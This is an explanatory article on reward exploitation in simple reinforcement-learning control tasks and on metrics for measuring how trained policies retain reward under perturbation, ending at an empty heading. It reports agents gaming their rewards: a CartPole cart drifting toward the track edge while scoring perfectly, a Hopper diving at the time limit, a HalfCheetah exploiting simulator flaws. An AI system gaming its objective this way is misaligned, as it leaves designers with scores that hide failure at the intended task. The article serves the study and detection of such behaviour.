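# Reward exploitation in simple control benchmarks and the measurement of robustness under perturbation

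## Simple control tasks and how an agent can exploit their rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The designer writes the reward as a stand-in for some task, such as balancing a pole or making a robot run. Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, happens when the agent earns a high reward through behaviour that does the task badly. Researchers often study it on small simulated machines. In a common test, they change the simulation after training, for example by making the pole heavier, the sensor noisier or the run longer, and measure how much reward the agent keeps. Exploitation is only one possible cause of a drop in reward.

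### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its environment, picks an action, and gets back a new observation and a reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy and is usually a neural network. According to the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide, this loop repeats until the episode ends, and a reset then starts a new one. An episode can end because of an event in the simulation, such as a pole falling, or because the time limit has run out.

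The return is the total reward in one episode. Benchmark scores are normally this plain sum, but training algorithms usually maximise a discounted version, in which later rewards count less. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) defines the discounted return using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on.

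Chance affects results in both training and evaluation. A training seed fixes the randomness of one training run (the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions and the starting states the agent meets), so each seed gives one trained policy. An evaluation episode is a single test run of a trained policy. *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning* (2020) trained an agent ten times with each method on the CartPole task, then tested each final policy on 100 runs from different starting positions. This gave a thousand episodes per method but only ten policies. Training once and testing that policy a thousand times would have measured its performance well, but would have shown almost nothing about whether the method would produce another like it.

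### The tasks

Most experiments of this kind use Gymnasium, an open-source library with a standard interface between agents and environments (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, *Gymnasium*, 2024). Its best-known task is CartPole. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, the cart runs on a frictionless track, and at each step the agent pushes it left or right with a fixed force. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Under the rules in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, every step earns +1, and the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. *Emergent Models* (2026) reports that a policy that pushes at random averages a total reward of about 20 to 25 per episode.

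Three more of the Farama Foundation's tasks come from the same family. In *Pendulum*, the agent must swing a rod upright from a random angle and hold it there. In *Mountain Car*, an underpowered car starts in a valley and must rock back and forth to build enough speed to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. In *Acrobot*, the agent must swing the free end of a hanging two-link arm above a set height, using only a motor at the joint between the links.

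The harder tasks use walkers, which are jointed robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The agent sets the torque at every joint. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* is a single leg with a torso on top, and its *Half Cheetah* has a front leg and a back leg.

| Task | Reward at each step | Step limit | Range of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v1 | +1 | 500 | up to 500; official threshold 475 |
| Pendulum-v1 | −(angle² + 0.1 × angular velocity² + 0.001 × torque²) | 200 | about −3,255 to 0 |
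| MountainCar-v0 | −1 until the car reaches the flag | 200 | −200 if it never does |
| Acrobot-v1 | −1 until the arm reaches the height, then 0 | 500 | −500 to 0; official threshold −100 |
| Hopper-v5 | 1 while "healthy" + forward speed − 0.001 × squared torques | 1,000 | no fixed ceiling; official threshold 3,800 |
| HalfCheetah-v5 | forward speed − 0.1 × squared torques | 1,000 | no fixed ceiling |

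"Healthy" means roughly that the Hopper has not fallen, with its torso above a height of 0.7 and within 0.2 radians of vertical. The episode ends when the Hopper stops being healthy. Episodes of Walker2d, the two-legged walker, can also end early in this way, while HalfCheetah always runs until the time limit, as *Learning to Locomote* (2020) points out.

Under these rules, a Hopper that stands still for the whole episode collects about 1,000 points. To reach the threshold of 3,800, it must also average about 2.8 metres per second, but more than a quarter of that score still comes from not falling over. HalfCheetah's reward has no term for posture, so a cheetah that slides on its back earns as much as one that runs at the same speed with the same effort.

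### Proxy reward, true reward and an exact definition

The reward on which the agent trains is the proxy reward. The true reward is a separate measure of what the designer wants, hidden from the agent and used only for scoring. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built a formal definition on this pair. Write J₁(π) for the average return of a policy π under the first reward and J₂(π) for its average return under the second. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

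$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable over a set of policies if switching between policies in the set never raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. A switch that raises the proxy may still leave the true reward unchanged.

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, where the true reward is one point per clean room. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which earns more true reward. Leaving something out of a reward can be harmless or harmful, and it takes a calculation to find out which.

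The abstract states the main theorem as follows: over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions partly at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, so that every policy earns the same return under it. The full result allows one more case, in which both rewards rank all policies in the same order and the proxy is therefore as good as the true reward. A policy's average return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, with weights given by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of that space, so from a point inside it, a small move in any direction gives another valid policy. If neither reward is constant and their directions differ, some small move raises the return under one reward and lowers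 it under the other.

Under the definition used by Skalse and colleagues, nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable, so hackability is useless as a warning. They call the definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition also counts policies that do well on the true reward and badly on the proxy, which training is unlikely to find. With a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist. The proofs cover only environments with finitely many states, which excludes CartPole because its positions and speeds are continuous, but a hackable pair for CartPole is easy to build by hand.

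### The drifting cart

CartPole gives a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up, wherever the cart is on its track. A pole balances just as well on a cart moving at constant speed as on a stationary one. Suppose a policy lets the cart drift to the right at 0.2 metres per second. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds (Fivel, Rudman and Cohen, 2025, *Control-Optimized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Artificially Intelligent Autonomous Systems*), so a full 500-step episode takes ten seconds. The cart finishes two metres from the centre, 40 centimetres short of the edge, with a perfect score of 500. If the time limit were doubled, the cart would run off the track at about step 600.

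Whether this is exploitation depends on what the designer wanted. The drifting policy succeeds if the goal was to keep the pole up for ten seconds, but not if it was to keep the pole up indefinitely or the cart near the middle. Several teams have changed the task to address the cart's position. Fivel and colleagues cut the reward to zero whenever the cart was more than 0.1 metres from the centre, so that it would not settle at an arbitrary point on the track. In *Towards self-organized control* (2021), the reward falls smoothly from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edges. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) describes a version that never terminates, so the agent has to learn to stay in the scoring range with no boundary to end the episode.

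Take the 0.1-metre rule as the true reward and compare three policies. They are invented, and the numbers are plain arithmetic.

| Policy | Return, 500-step limit (proxy) | Steps near the centre, 500-step limit (true) | Return, 1,000-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: stays central, never drops the pole | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Drifting: moves right at 0.2 m/s | 500 | 25 | about 600 |
| Clumsy: stays central, drops the pole at step 490 | 490 | 490 | 490 |

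The drifting and clumsy policies satisfy the definition of a hackable pair. The proxy puts the drifting one ahead by ten points and the true reward puts it behind by 465. (Drifting against steady would not do, since the proxy ties them.)

In the last column, the longer episode separates the drifting policy from the steady one, as intended, but the clumsy policy scores worst of the three even though it exploits nothing. The drifting policy's raw return rises from 500 to 600, so its retention ratio, the return after the change divided by the return before, would be 1.2. Its decline is visible only when its return is compared with the new maximum of 1,000. The second column shows the drift without any perturbation, so logging the cart's position would have been enough to detect it.

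Carts do leave the track in practice. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) counts every such exit as a fault, regardless of the reward collected, because running off the end could cause damage, whereas a fallen pole is part of normal operation. Of 2,111 sampled episodes, 733 contained this fault. The agent was mediocre, averaging 124 steps out of a possible 200, and 611 of the sampled episodes came from its training phase. The count is good evidence that return and safety can diverge on CartPole, but it does not show that any policy earned a perfect score while its cart drifted toward the edge.

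Pardo and colleagues gave an agent controlling Hopper, a simulated robot, the remaining time as an extra input. It learned to hop forward efficiently and then dive as time ran out, gaining a little distance. They call this a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. The dive is correct if the task really ends after 300 steps, but if the robot should keep going, it is a failure that the score does not capture. The researchers also trained agents to treat the time limit as an interruption, by adding an estimate of the reward still to come after the cut-off. A Hopper trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million. One of their standard agents, trained without discounting, stayed in place and collected the bonus for being upright.

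### Three reasons for a falling score

A policy that scores well in training but badly after the environment changes may have exploited the reward, as the drifting cart did. If so, its behaviour was already wrong in training, and the change only caused that behaviour to lower its score.

An agent may instead exploit the simulator or a fixed starting state, even when the reward expresses the designer's wishes perfectly well. Skalse and colleagues cite a HalfCheetah that learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Benchmarks can also contain ordinary bugs. Before version 5, Hopper gave its health bonus even on steps when the robot was unhealthy. This had little effect under the default rules, which end the episode at the first such step, but the error remained in a standard benchmark through several versions. The original cart-pole system began every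 episode with all four variables at zero, and *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning* notes that the later Gym version randomises them. With a fixed start and deterministic physics, a memorised list of 500 pushes would get the maximum score without using any observations. The starting state still varies only slightly in some benchmarks, by at most 0.05 either way in CartPole and 0.005 in Hopper, whereas Pendulum starts anywhere on the circle.

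The policy may instead be brittle. In the standard tasks, the force an agent requests is applied exactly and immediately. Real motors lag and overshoot, so Fivel and colleagues put a simulated electric motor and its controller between the agent's command and the cart. If a policy trained only with instant force fails to balance the pole with such a motor, it has not exploited its reward, because it did the intended task under the conditions it was trained in.

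The return under perturbation looks much the same in all three cases. The true reward in the unchanged environment helps most in telling them apart, since it is low for the drifting cart and high for the brittle policy. It helps less with simulator errors, because a cheetah that gains impossible speed from a flaw in the physics does well on any true reward that measures distance. To detect this, someone has to watch the robot move or run the policy in a corrected simulator.

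### Why such small tasks

The obvious reason to use simple control tasks is that they need little compute. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives the usual reasons for choosing CartPole and Mountain Car: they are open source, widely used, and fast enough for large experiments. Its search for faulty CartPole episodes took 89 minutes on average on a rented cloud machine, short enough to repeat the search twenty times. The tasks are also easy to inspect. CartPole's whole state is four numbers, and plotting one of them against time shows the drift.

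Simple control tasks are also easy to alter. Gravity in Pendulum and the range of starting states in CartPole are each a single setting. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, users can set the walkers' reward weights and health limits and swap in a different robot. Adding a deliberate loophole takes little more work. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated arm earns 50 extra points for keeping its tip in one small region for 15 steps.

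CartPole's score stops at 500, so it cannot rank policies that all reach that limit, such as one that holds the cart steady and one that lets it drift. The name also covers several different tasks. Version 0 stops at 200 steps and version 1 at 500, *Emergent Models* uses caps of 500 and 800, and some of the teams above changed the reward. A drifting policy that looks perfect under one cap fails under another. *Learning to Locomote* describes a similar problem with the walkers, where the handling of episode endings affects both the final policy and its return but often goes undocumented.

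A more serious limitation is that a machine with four state variables and two actions can be exploited in only a few ways. A researcher can list most of them in advance, which is rarely possible in a larger system, so a test that detects the drifting cart finds something its designer already knew to look for. The simulation also leaves out difficulties that matter on real equipment. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) returned to CartPole with a physical rig built from standard industrial parts, on which the agent had to swing the pole up as well as balance it. They describe the physical system as harder than the simulated benchmark. To cope with its delays, they had to give the network a history of earlier states and actions along with the current state.

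## How reward retention is calculated and what it leaves out

A retention figure compares the return a trained policy earns in its unchanged (nominal) environment with the return it earns after a perturbation, a deliberate change to that environment. The policy has to stay fixed. *Robust-Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this post-training evaluation because the disturbance appears only in testing. In the paper's other setting, the disturbance is also present during training, so the score depends partly on how well the agent learned to cope with it.

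Tests of learning under perturbation and tests of fixed policies can produce very similar graphs. López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, plot return against sensor delay, but they train new policies at every delay. Their curves show how hard a delayed task is to learn, but don't measure how much return a policy trained without delay would keep if delay were added. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, corrupt the reward during training, which also tests learning. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) tests fixed policies. It trains them on ordinary CartPole and varies the actions, the pushing force and the pole length only during evaluation.

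Researchers have no standard way to turn the two returns into a score. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) called this a severe problem and proposed their own measure. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) found that most studies still used custom code with different perturbation sizes and metrics, which made their claims hard to compare.

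### Scoring a single change

Write R₀ for the mean return in the nominal environment, R_δ for the mean return after a change of size δ, and R_ref for the mean return of a reference policy, usually one that acts at random. Three simple scores follow:

$$\text{retention ratio} = \frac{R_\delta}{R_0}, \qquad \text{normalised retention} = \frac{R_\delta - R_{\text{ref}}}{R_0 - R_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \text{absolute drop} = R_0 - R_\delta.$$

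Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025), in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, use the absolute drop and call it the generalisation gap. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) uses a version of the plain ratio, but perturbs the weights of the policy network, not the physics. One of its measures is how far the weights can move before the median return of the perturbed copies falls below 90% of the original's. *Thermodynamics of Learning* (2026), a theoretical work from outside the field of control, defines both a "retention gap" and a "retention ratio", and permits the ratio only when the original value is positive.

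*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) uses the measure closest to normalised retention. It assigns 0 to a random policy and 1 to Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment, trained without delay. A method that scores 0.8 has achieved 80% of the undelayed Dreamer's gain over the random policy. The method may have kept more or less than 80% of its own undelayed gain, because the formula does not include its undelayed score.

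With several trained policies, reward retention also depends on whether the researcher averages the policies' ratios or takes the ratio of their mean returns. Suppose perturbation reduces one policy's return from 500 to 250 and leaves another's at 100. The mean of their two ratios is 0.75, but the ratio of their mean returns is 350/600, or 0.58. Either method is defensible if the researcher reports which one was used. A confidence interval for retention has to account for uncertainty in the returns both with and without perturbation.

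### Scoring a range of changes

Most studies measure return at several sizes of perturbation and must then summarise the resulting curve. The strictest summary is the worst case, which is the lowest mean return over the set of perturbations. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) varies two physical quantities, such as body mass and friction, on a square grid centred on the nominal environment. Its "ρ-robustness" score is the lowest mean return among the environments ρ grid steps from the centre. *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark suite for walkers, reports both the worst and the average score over a set of environments. *UACER* (2025) averages over a sweep of mass and friction during training, then trains an adversary against the finished policy and scores the policy against that adversary.

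Another common summary is the area under the curve, or AUC, of return against perturbation size. With tests at sizes δ₀ to δ_K, the trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points by straight lines and adds up the strips:

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{R_{\delta_k} + R_{\delta_{k+1}}}{2}\,(\delta_{k+1} - \delta_k).$$

Zhang, Wang and Boedecker divide the area by the width of the tested range, which gives an average return in ordinary reward units. Mohan and colleagues divide the area by the corresponding figure for the undisturbed policy, so 1.0 means no loss. López and Cruz first fit a smooth falling curve, subtract a random policy's return, and set negative values to zero. They then divide by the gap between the random policy's return and that of the best single episode in the whole study. *RORL* (2022) takes a plain mean of the returns at rising attack strengths, and a weighted mean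 that counts stronger attacks more.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is calculated from the returns of individual episodes. At the 10% level, it is the mean return of the worst 10% of episodes, so a few disastrous runs show up in it even when the overall average is good. Mohan and colleagues include CVaR in their software, and Gu and colleagues list it as a possible robustness metric, although they mostly report plain performance.

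These scores can be far apart for the same policy. In an invented example, a CartPole policy averages a reward of 500 with both the normal pole and one 10% heavier, 300 with a pole 20% heavier, and 100 with a pole 40% heavier. A random policy averages 22. Of 100 episodes with the pole 20% heavier, 50 reach the 500-step limit, 40 end at step 115, and 10 end at step 40.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
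|---|---|---|
| Retention ratio, pole 20% heavier | 300 / 500 | 0.60 |
| Normalised retention, pole 20% heavier | (300 − 22) / (500 − 22) | 0.58 |
| Absolute drop, pole 20% heavier | 500 − 300 | 200 |
| CVaR at 10%, pole 20% heavier | mean of the ten worst episodes | 40 |
| Worst case over the four poles | lowest mean | 100 |
| Area divided by range | (50 + 40 + 40) / 0.4 | 325 |
| Area divided by range and nominal return | 325 / 500 | 0.65 |
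| Plain mean of the four returns | 1,400 / 4 | 350 |
| Mean weighted 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2,800 / 10 | 280 |

The range is also the researcher's choice. If the tests had stopped at 20% heavier, the score of 0.65 would have been 0.90.

An AUC measured against a fixed scale mixes the starting level with the rate of decline. A policy that always earns half the maximum scores 0.5, and so does one that starts at the maximum and falls in a straight line to zero. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attack the camera images of four Dreamer-style agents and report a "clean-normalized" AUC, but for control-suite tasks they divide by a fixed 1,000. Under random image noise, the original Dreamer scores 0.804 and a variant called Dreamer-Pro scores 0.597. Without noise, the two agents averaged 943 and 859. Dividing by those averages instead gives 0.85 and 0.69, so part of the published gap comes from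 Dreamer-Pro's lower score without noise.

Like the formulas, the names are not standardised. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) defines three separate retention quantities and warns that they are "easy to conflate", while *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) uses "policy retention" to mean something else. "Normalised AUC" also has more than one meaning. In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the formula closely resembles López and Cruz's, but the horizontal axis is training time, so the score measures how quickly an agent learns.

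### Where the arithmetic misleads

The plain ratio is misleading when returns are negative. If a policy on Pendulum, where no return can exceed zero, falls from −150 to −300, its retention ratio is 2.0, which looks like a doubling of performance. Normalised against a random policy that scores −1,200, its retention is 900/1,050, or 0.86. The starting return of −150 is realistic, as several methods in López and Cruz's undelayed tests averaged between −139 and −157. Returns on walking tasks can also be negative. *RRLS* reports an average worst-case return of −546 on HalfCheetah for TD3, a standard learning algorithm.

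The retention ratio also depends on where the designer put the zero of the reward scale. Pendulum episodes always last 200 steps, so adding a constant to every step's reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount. This changes the ratio without changing the policies' behaviour or ranking.

| Constant added per step | Nominal return | Perturbed return | Random policy | Retention ratio | Normalised retention |
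|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −150 | −300 | −1,200 | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 50 | −100 | −1,000 | −2.00 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 800 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Subtracting a reference score removes the constant only when all episodes have the same length. Hopper's health bonus is constant at each step, but the robot receives it only while upright. A Hopper might earn 1,000 points for staying healthy and 2,500 for moving forward. If a change in friction makes it stand still for the whole episode, it keeps 1,000 of its 3,500 points, a ratio of 0.29. Subtracting a random policy's score barely changes this ratio, because a random policy falls almost at once. Subtracting the score of a robot that stands still gives a ratio of zero, which correctly reflects that the Hopper no longer hops.

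CartPole's 500-step cap hides declines in performance above it. Suppose policy A could balance the pole for 2,000 steps in the nominal environment and 600 after a perturbation, while policy B could manage 520 and 450. With the cap, A has a retention ratio of 1.0 and B has a ratio of 0.9. Without it, A loses 70% of its balancing time and B loses about 13%. Running both policies with a much higher limit and recording when they fail would show that B is more robust by this measure. Under the 200-step cap that Wang and colleagues used, both policies would have a ratio of 1.0.

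Ties at the cap are common in published results. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), an ordinary agent and one that picks actions by their worst-case value both score 500 on every training seed without disturbance. Under random disturbance, their means are 290.9 and 483.5, giving retention ratios of 0.58 and 0.97. On one seed, however, both still score 500 under random disturbance and under a stronger, optimised attack, so the test cannot rank them on that seed.

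A weak nominal score can raise the ratio because the policy has little return to lose. A CartPole policy that falls from 500 to 300 keeps 60%, while one that falls from 30 to 27 keeps 90% and can barely balance the pole. The poor policy still scores higher after normalising against a random score of 22, with 0.63 (5/8) compared with 0.58 for the good one. Normalising also makes the poor policy's score unstable, since a perturbed return of 24 instead of 27 would have given 0.25. Mohan and colleagues measured ratios above one for a policy close to random play, and warned against reading them as robustness. A filter meant to remove outlying observations pushed the same policy's ratio to about −16.6. Retention figures are therefore hard to interpret without the nominal return. *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes HalfCheetah as "retaining moderate rewards" of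 around 1,500 under strong attack and suggests that parts of its network may be robust, but 1,500 would be 75% of a nominal return of 2,000 and only 25% of 6,000.

Dividing a return by the length of its episode can favour policies that fail early if a fall ends the episode. A policy that earns 0.95 per step and drops the pole at step 40 would score higher than one that earns 0.90 per step for 250 steps. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) uses this kind of average in its cart-pole tests, with a reward based on how close the system stays to its target. With CartPole's standard reward of one point per step, every policy would average 1.

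The scale may also move when the environment changes. Stronger gravity can make Pendulum harder for any controller. If the best achievable return fell from −140 to −280, a policy that dropped from −150 to −300 would be about as close to the best as before. Training a new policy in the changed environment gives an estimate of what is achievable there. Changing the reward function moves the scale most directly. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures return on Hopper and other tasks as the reward function shifts. If a shift halved Hopper's health bonus, a robot standing still would lose half its return without moving any differently.

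### Retention and honest behaviour

Even a retention figure that avoids all these problems does not show whether the policy was exploiting its reward. The cases below reuse the cart that drifts right at 0.2 metres per second, and the true reward is again the number of steps spent within 0.1 metres of the centre. The policies that don't exploit their reward keep the cart within that range. All the numbers are invented.

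| Policy | Change | Proxy return, before → after | Retention ratio | True return, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Pole 10% heavier | 500 → 500 | 1.00 | 25 → 25 |
| Drifting | Track ends at 1.2 m, not 2.4 m | 500 → 300 | 0.60 | 25 → 25 |
| Honest, tolerant | Pole 10% heavier | 500 → 500 | 1.00 | 500 → 500 |
| Honest, tolerant | Track ends at 1.2 m, not 2.4 m | 500 → 500 | 1.00 | 500 → 500 |
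| Honest, finely tuned | Motor responds late | 500 → 150 | 0.30 | 500 → 150 |
| Honest, tolerant | Position sensor reads 0.5 m off | 500 → 500 | 1.00 | 500 → 30 |
| Honest, tolerant | Motor almost without power | 500 → 40 | 0.08 | 500 → 40 |

High retention is neither sufficient nor necessary for a policy to be doing the intended task. The drifting policy keeps all of its return with a heavier pole, because its exploit depends on the length of the track and not on the pole's weight. The finely tuned policy does the intended task but loses 70% of its return when the motor lags, so it ranks below the drifting policy on retention.

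Control engineers have long known of controllers that are fragile even though they don't exploit a flaw in their reward. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) revisits Doyle's example, a small system in which a controller that rejects disturbances very well can tolerate only small errors in the model of that system. The reward favoured disturbance rejection, a sensible objective, but maximising it gave small safety margins. Adding random perturbations to the controller's output during training widened the margins but lowered the reward.

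### When a drop is evidence of exploitation

A drop in return counts as evidence of exploitation if the change disables the suspected exploit and leaves the intended task feasible. Shortening the track meets both conditions because the drifting cart reaches the new edge at step 300, while a cart that stays in the middle never gets near it. The agent cannot observe where the track ends, so it pushes the cart exactly as before until the episode stops. The drop therefore cannot be due to brittleness, which would be much harder to rule out if the change affected the motor or the sensors.

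The researcher needs to know what the exploit might be before choosing the change. A heavier pole is a reasonable test of robustness, but it does not reveal whether a policy relies on spare track. Passing the short-track test shows only that a policy does not rely on the outer part of the track. The policy could still rely on a flaw in the simulator or a predictable starting state.

Researchers also need to check that the task is still possible in the changed environment. The weak motor in the last row barely moves the cart, so no policy can balance the pole, and policies that learned the intended task fail along with those that exploit the reward. Researchers can check feasibility by running a policy already known to do the intended task. If none exists, they can train a new one in the changed environment and see whether it scores well on the true reward. If it doesn't, the task may still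 be possible, because training may have gone badly.

A drop is stronger evidence of exploitation when fewer honest policies show the same drop. Suppose one policy in ten exploits its reward, and a certain change causes a large drop in 90% of the exploiting policies and 30% of the honest ones. Among 1,000 policies, 90 exploiting and 270 honest policies would show the drop, so a policy that shows it has a 25% chance of being an exploiter. If a better-aimed change caused the drop in the same 90% of exploiting policies but only 2% of honest ones, 90 exploiting and 18 honest policies would show it, and the chance would rise to 83%.

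### Tracking the proxy and the true return

The return in these tests is normally the proxy return. Researchers also need to record the true return, both before and after the change. In the nominal environment, the true return already reveals the drifting cart. After the change, it can also reveal a failure that doesn't affect the proxy return, as the table shows. When the position sensor is off by half a metre, the honest policy centres its cart in the wrong place. The pole stays up and the proxy return stays at 500, but the true return falls to 30.

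Looking only at the true return would also lose information, because a low true return can have different causes. If the proxy return is high, the agent has found a way to score without doing the task. If the proxy return is also low, the agent may have failed to learn.

Charvet and colleagues found the opposite mismatch between return and task, in which return made good controllers look worse than they were. They trained a controller on a single pendulum or cart-pole, then tested how well it coped with changes in the pole's length and mass. Their method rewrites physical quantities as dimensionless ratios, for example dividing the cart's position by the pole's length and the pushing force by the pole's weight. A policy that works on these ratios can carry over to a longer or heavier pole because its observations and actions are rescaled.

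Their reward falls as the system gets further from the target state, and during the experiments they found it "not sufficient" to show whether a controller could stabilise the system. A slower controller loses points even if it stabilises the system, because it spends fewer steps near the target. If a controller loses five points per step while swinging a pendulum up, one that takes 30 steps loses 150 points and one that takes 60 loses 300, even though both may then hold the pendulum upright perfectly well. A controller also gets a lower return if it brings the system to rest slightly away from the target.

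They therefore added a success rate. An episode counts as a success if the velocities are close to zero at its last step, within a threshold ε:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\text{final velocities of episode } i \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of zero}\}.$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The evaluation used 100 episodes from different starting points and a threshold of 0.05. By this measure, the ordinary pendulum controller already handled a fair range of lengths and masses, and the dimensionless version extended that range. On the cart-pole, the dimensionless controller succeeded over a much wider set of combinations. However, the dimensionless method needs to know the current length and mass, which gives it an advantage over the ordinary controller, which doesn't have this information.

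Charvet and colleagues also measure a "controllable area", the region of lengths and masses in which the return stays above a chosen fraction of the controller's best. This shows where a policy works, which a single average does not, but it has the same problem with negative rewards. With a best return of −150 and a fraction of 0.9, the threshold would be −135, so even the controller's best return would fall below it.

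The success rate can detect some reward exploitation, although its designers did not intend it to. A cart drifting at 0.2 metres per second exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so it would fail even with a perfect CartPole score. But the test checks only velocity, so a pendulum hanging motionless at the bottom would pass, and so might one measured at the top of a swing, where its speed is momentarily zero. Return is a better check for the hanging pendulum, which in Gymnasium's version loses almost ten points at every step, or nearly 2,000 over an episode.

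## Testing trained policies under changed physics, noise and starting states

Since 2017, researchers have tested trained policies with heavier robots, noisy sensors, sudden pushes and unfamiliar starting positions. Most of the drops in return they found are signs of brittleness. The clearest cases of exploitation come from studies that had a measure of success besides return.

### The protocol

A full test has five steps:

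1. Train several policies in the nominal environment, each with its own training seed.
2. Freeze the policies, so that nothing in the test changes them.
3. Choose a parameter, such as the pole's mass, and a range of values that includes the nominal one.
4. Run a set of evaluation episodes with every policy at each value, and record the return and, if possible, a true reward.
5. Average the episodes of each policy and plot the averages against the parameter.

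Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) give one of the most thorough examples of such testing in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 12 policies for each task and algorithm, then ran 20 test episodes per policy in each condition.

Many agents rescale their observations using a running average of past observations. If that average keeps updating during the test, the agent partly adapts to the change even though its network is frozen. The researcher has to decide whether to keep the random variation in actions that helped the policy explore during training. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017), one kind of Hopper policy scored an average of 3,466 with that variation and 3,651 without it. Switching the variation off only for the perturbed runs would therefore hide part of the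 drop in performance.

How long a change lasts matters too. Zhao and colleagues separate noise, which they draw afresh at every time step, from a shift in the environment, which they draw once and hold for the whole episode. Gusts of wind are noise, and a steady headwind is a shift. Gusts in opposite directions partly cancel out, but the policy has to cope with a headwind until the episode ends.

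Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, tested frozen policies under perturbation and also trained policies under perturbation, using the same tasks for both. One task was a cart-pole that has to swing its pole up before balancing it. They first took a policy trained without disturbances and varied physical properties such as the pole's length and mass. Across the four tasks, many of the changes made the trained policy fail completely.

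In the second experiment, the pole's length changed between training episodes. The normal length was 1.0, the narrowest range was 0.9 to 1.1, and the widest was 0.3 to 3.0. Wider ranges slowed learning. Only the first experiment measured retention.

The first experiment measured only return, so its failures show brittleness. In the same study, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also counted how often agents broke safety limits that the reward left out, which required no perturbation. The cart-pole agents often exceeded limits on the cart's position and acceleration while swinging the pole up. If the designer wanted the cart to respect those limits, this count is closer to evidence of exploitation than any of the perturbation curves.

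### Gaits that work only near their usual path

Rajeswaran and colleagues were among the first to examine how narrow the standard walking benchmarks are. They trained simple policies, some of which were weighted sums of the observations, and matched or nearly matched the published scores of neural networks on most tasks. On Hopper, the best simple policy scored 3,810, compared with 3,668 for the published network.

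These good scores depended on the starting state. The walker began each episode upright and close to its normal stride, and the episode ended if it fell. Training therefore gave the policy almost no experience of other positions. A small push knocked the walker down, and it could not get up. A simulated swimmer could not turn back after the researchers changed its heading. Rajeswaran and colleagues call such policies "trajectory-centric" because they work only near the path they followed in training.

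The researchers then widened the range of starting states, with some walker episodes beginning with the robot lying on the ground and the swimmer starting at random headings. They also adjusted the rewards to match, removed the rule that ended an episode after a fall, and altered some masses and motor strengths. To test the resulting policies, they pushed the hopper and walker for half a second and turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees in either direction. None of the agents had encountered these disturbances in training, and the policies trained from varied starting states did best.

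Several things changed at once in the new tasks, so comparing them with the original benchmarks cannot isolate the effect of the starting states. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore included a fairer comparison, a version that removed early endings but kept the usual narrow range of starting states. They also measured distance travelled instead of return, so a robot could not score well by standing still. The result is good evidence of brittleness. The walker walked under normal conditions, but its training had never required it to recover from a push.

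### Noise and altered bodies in Walker2d

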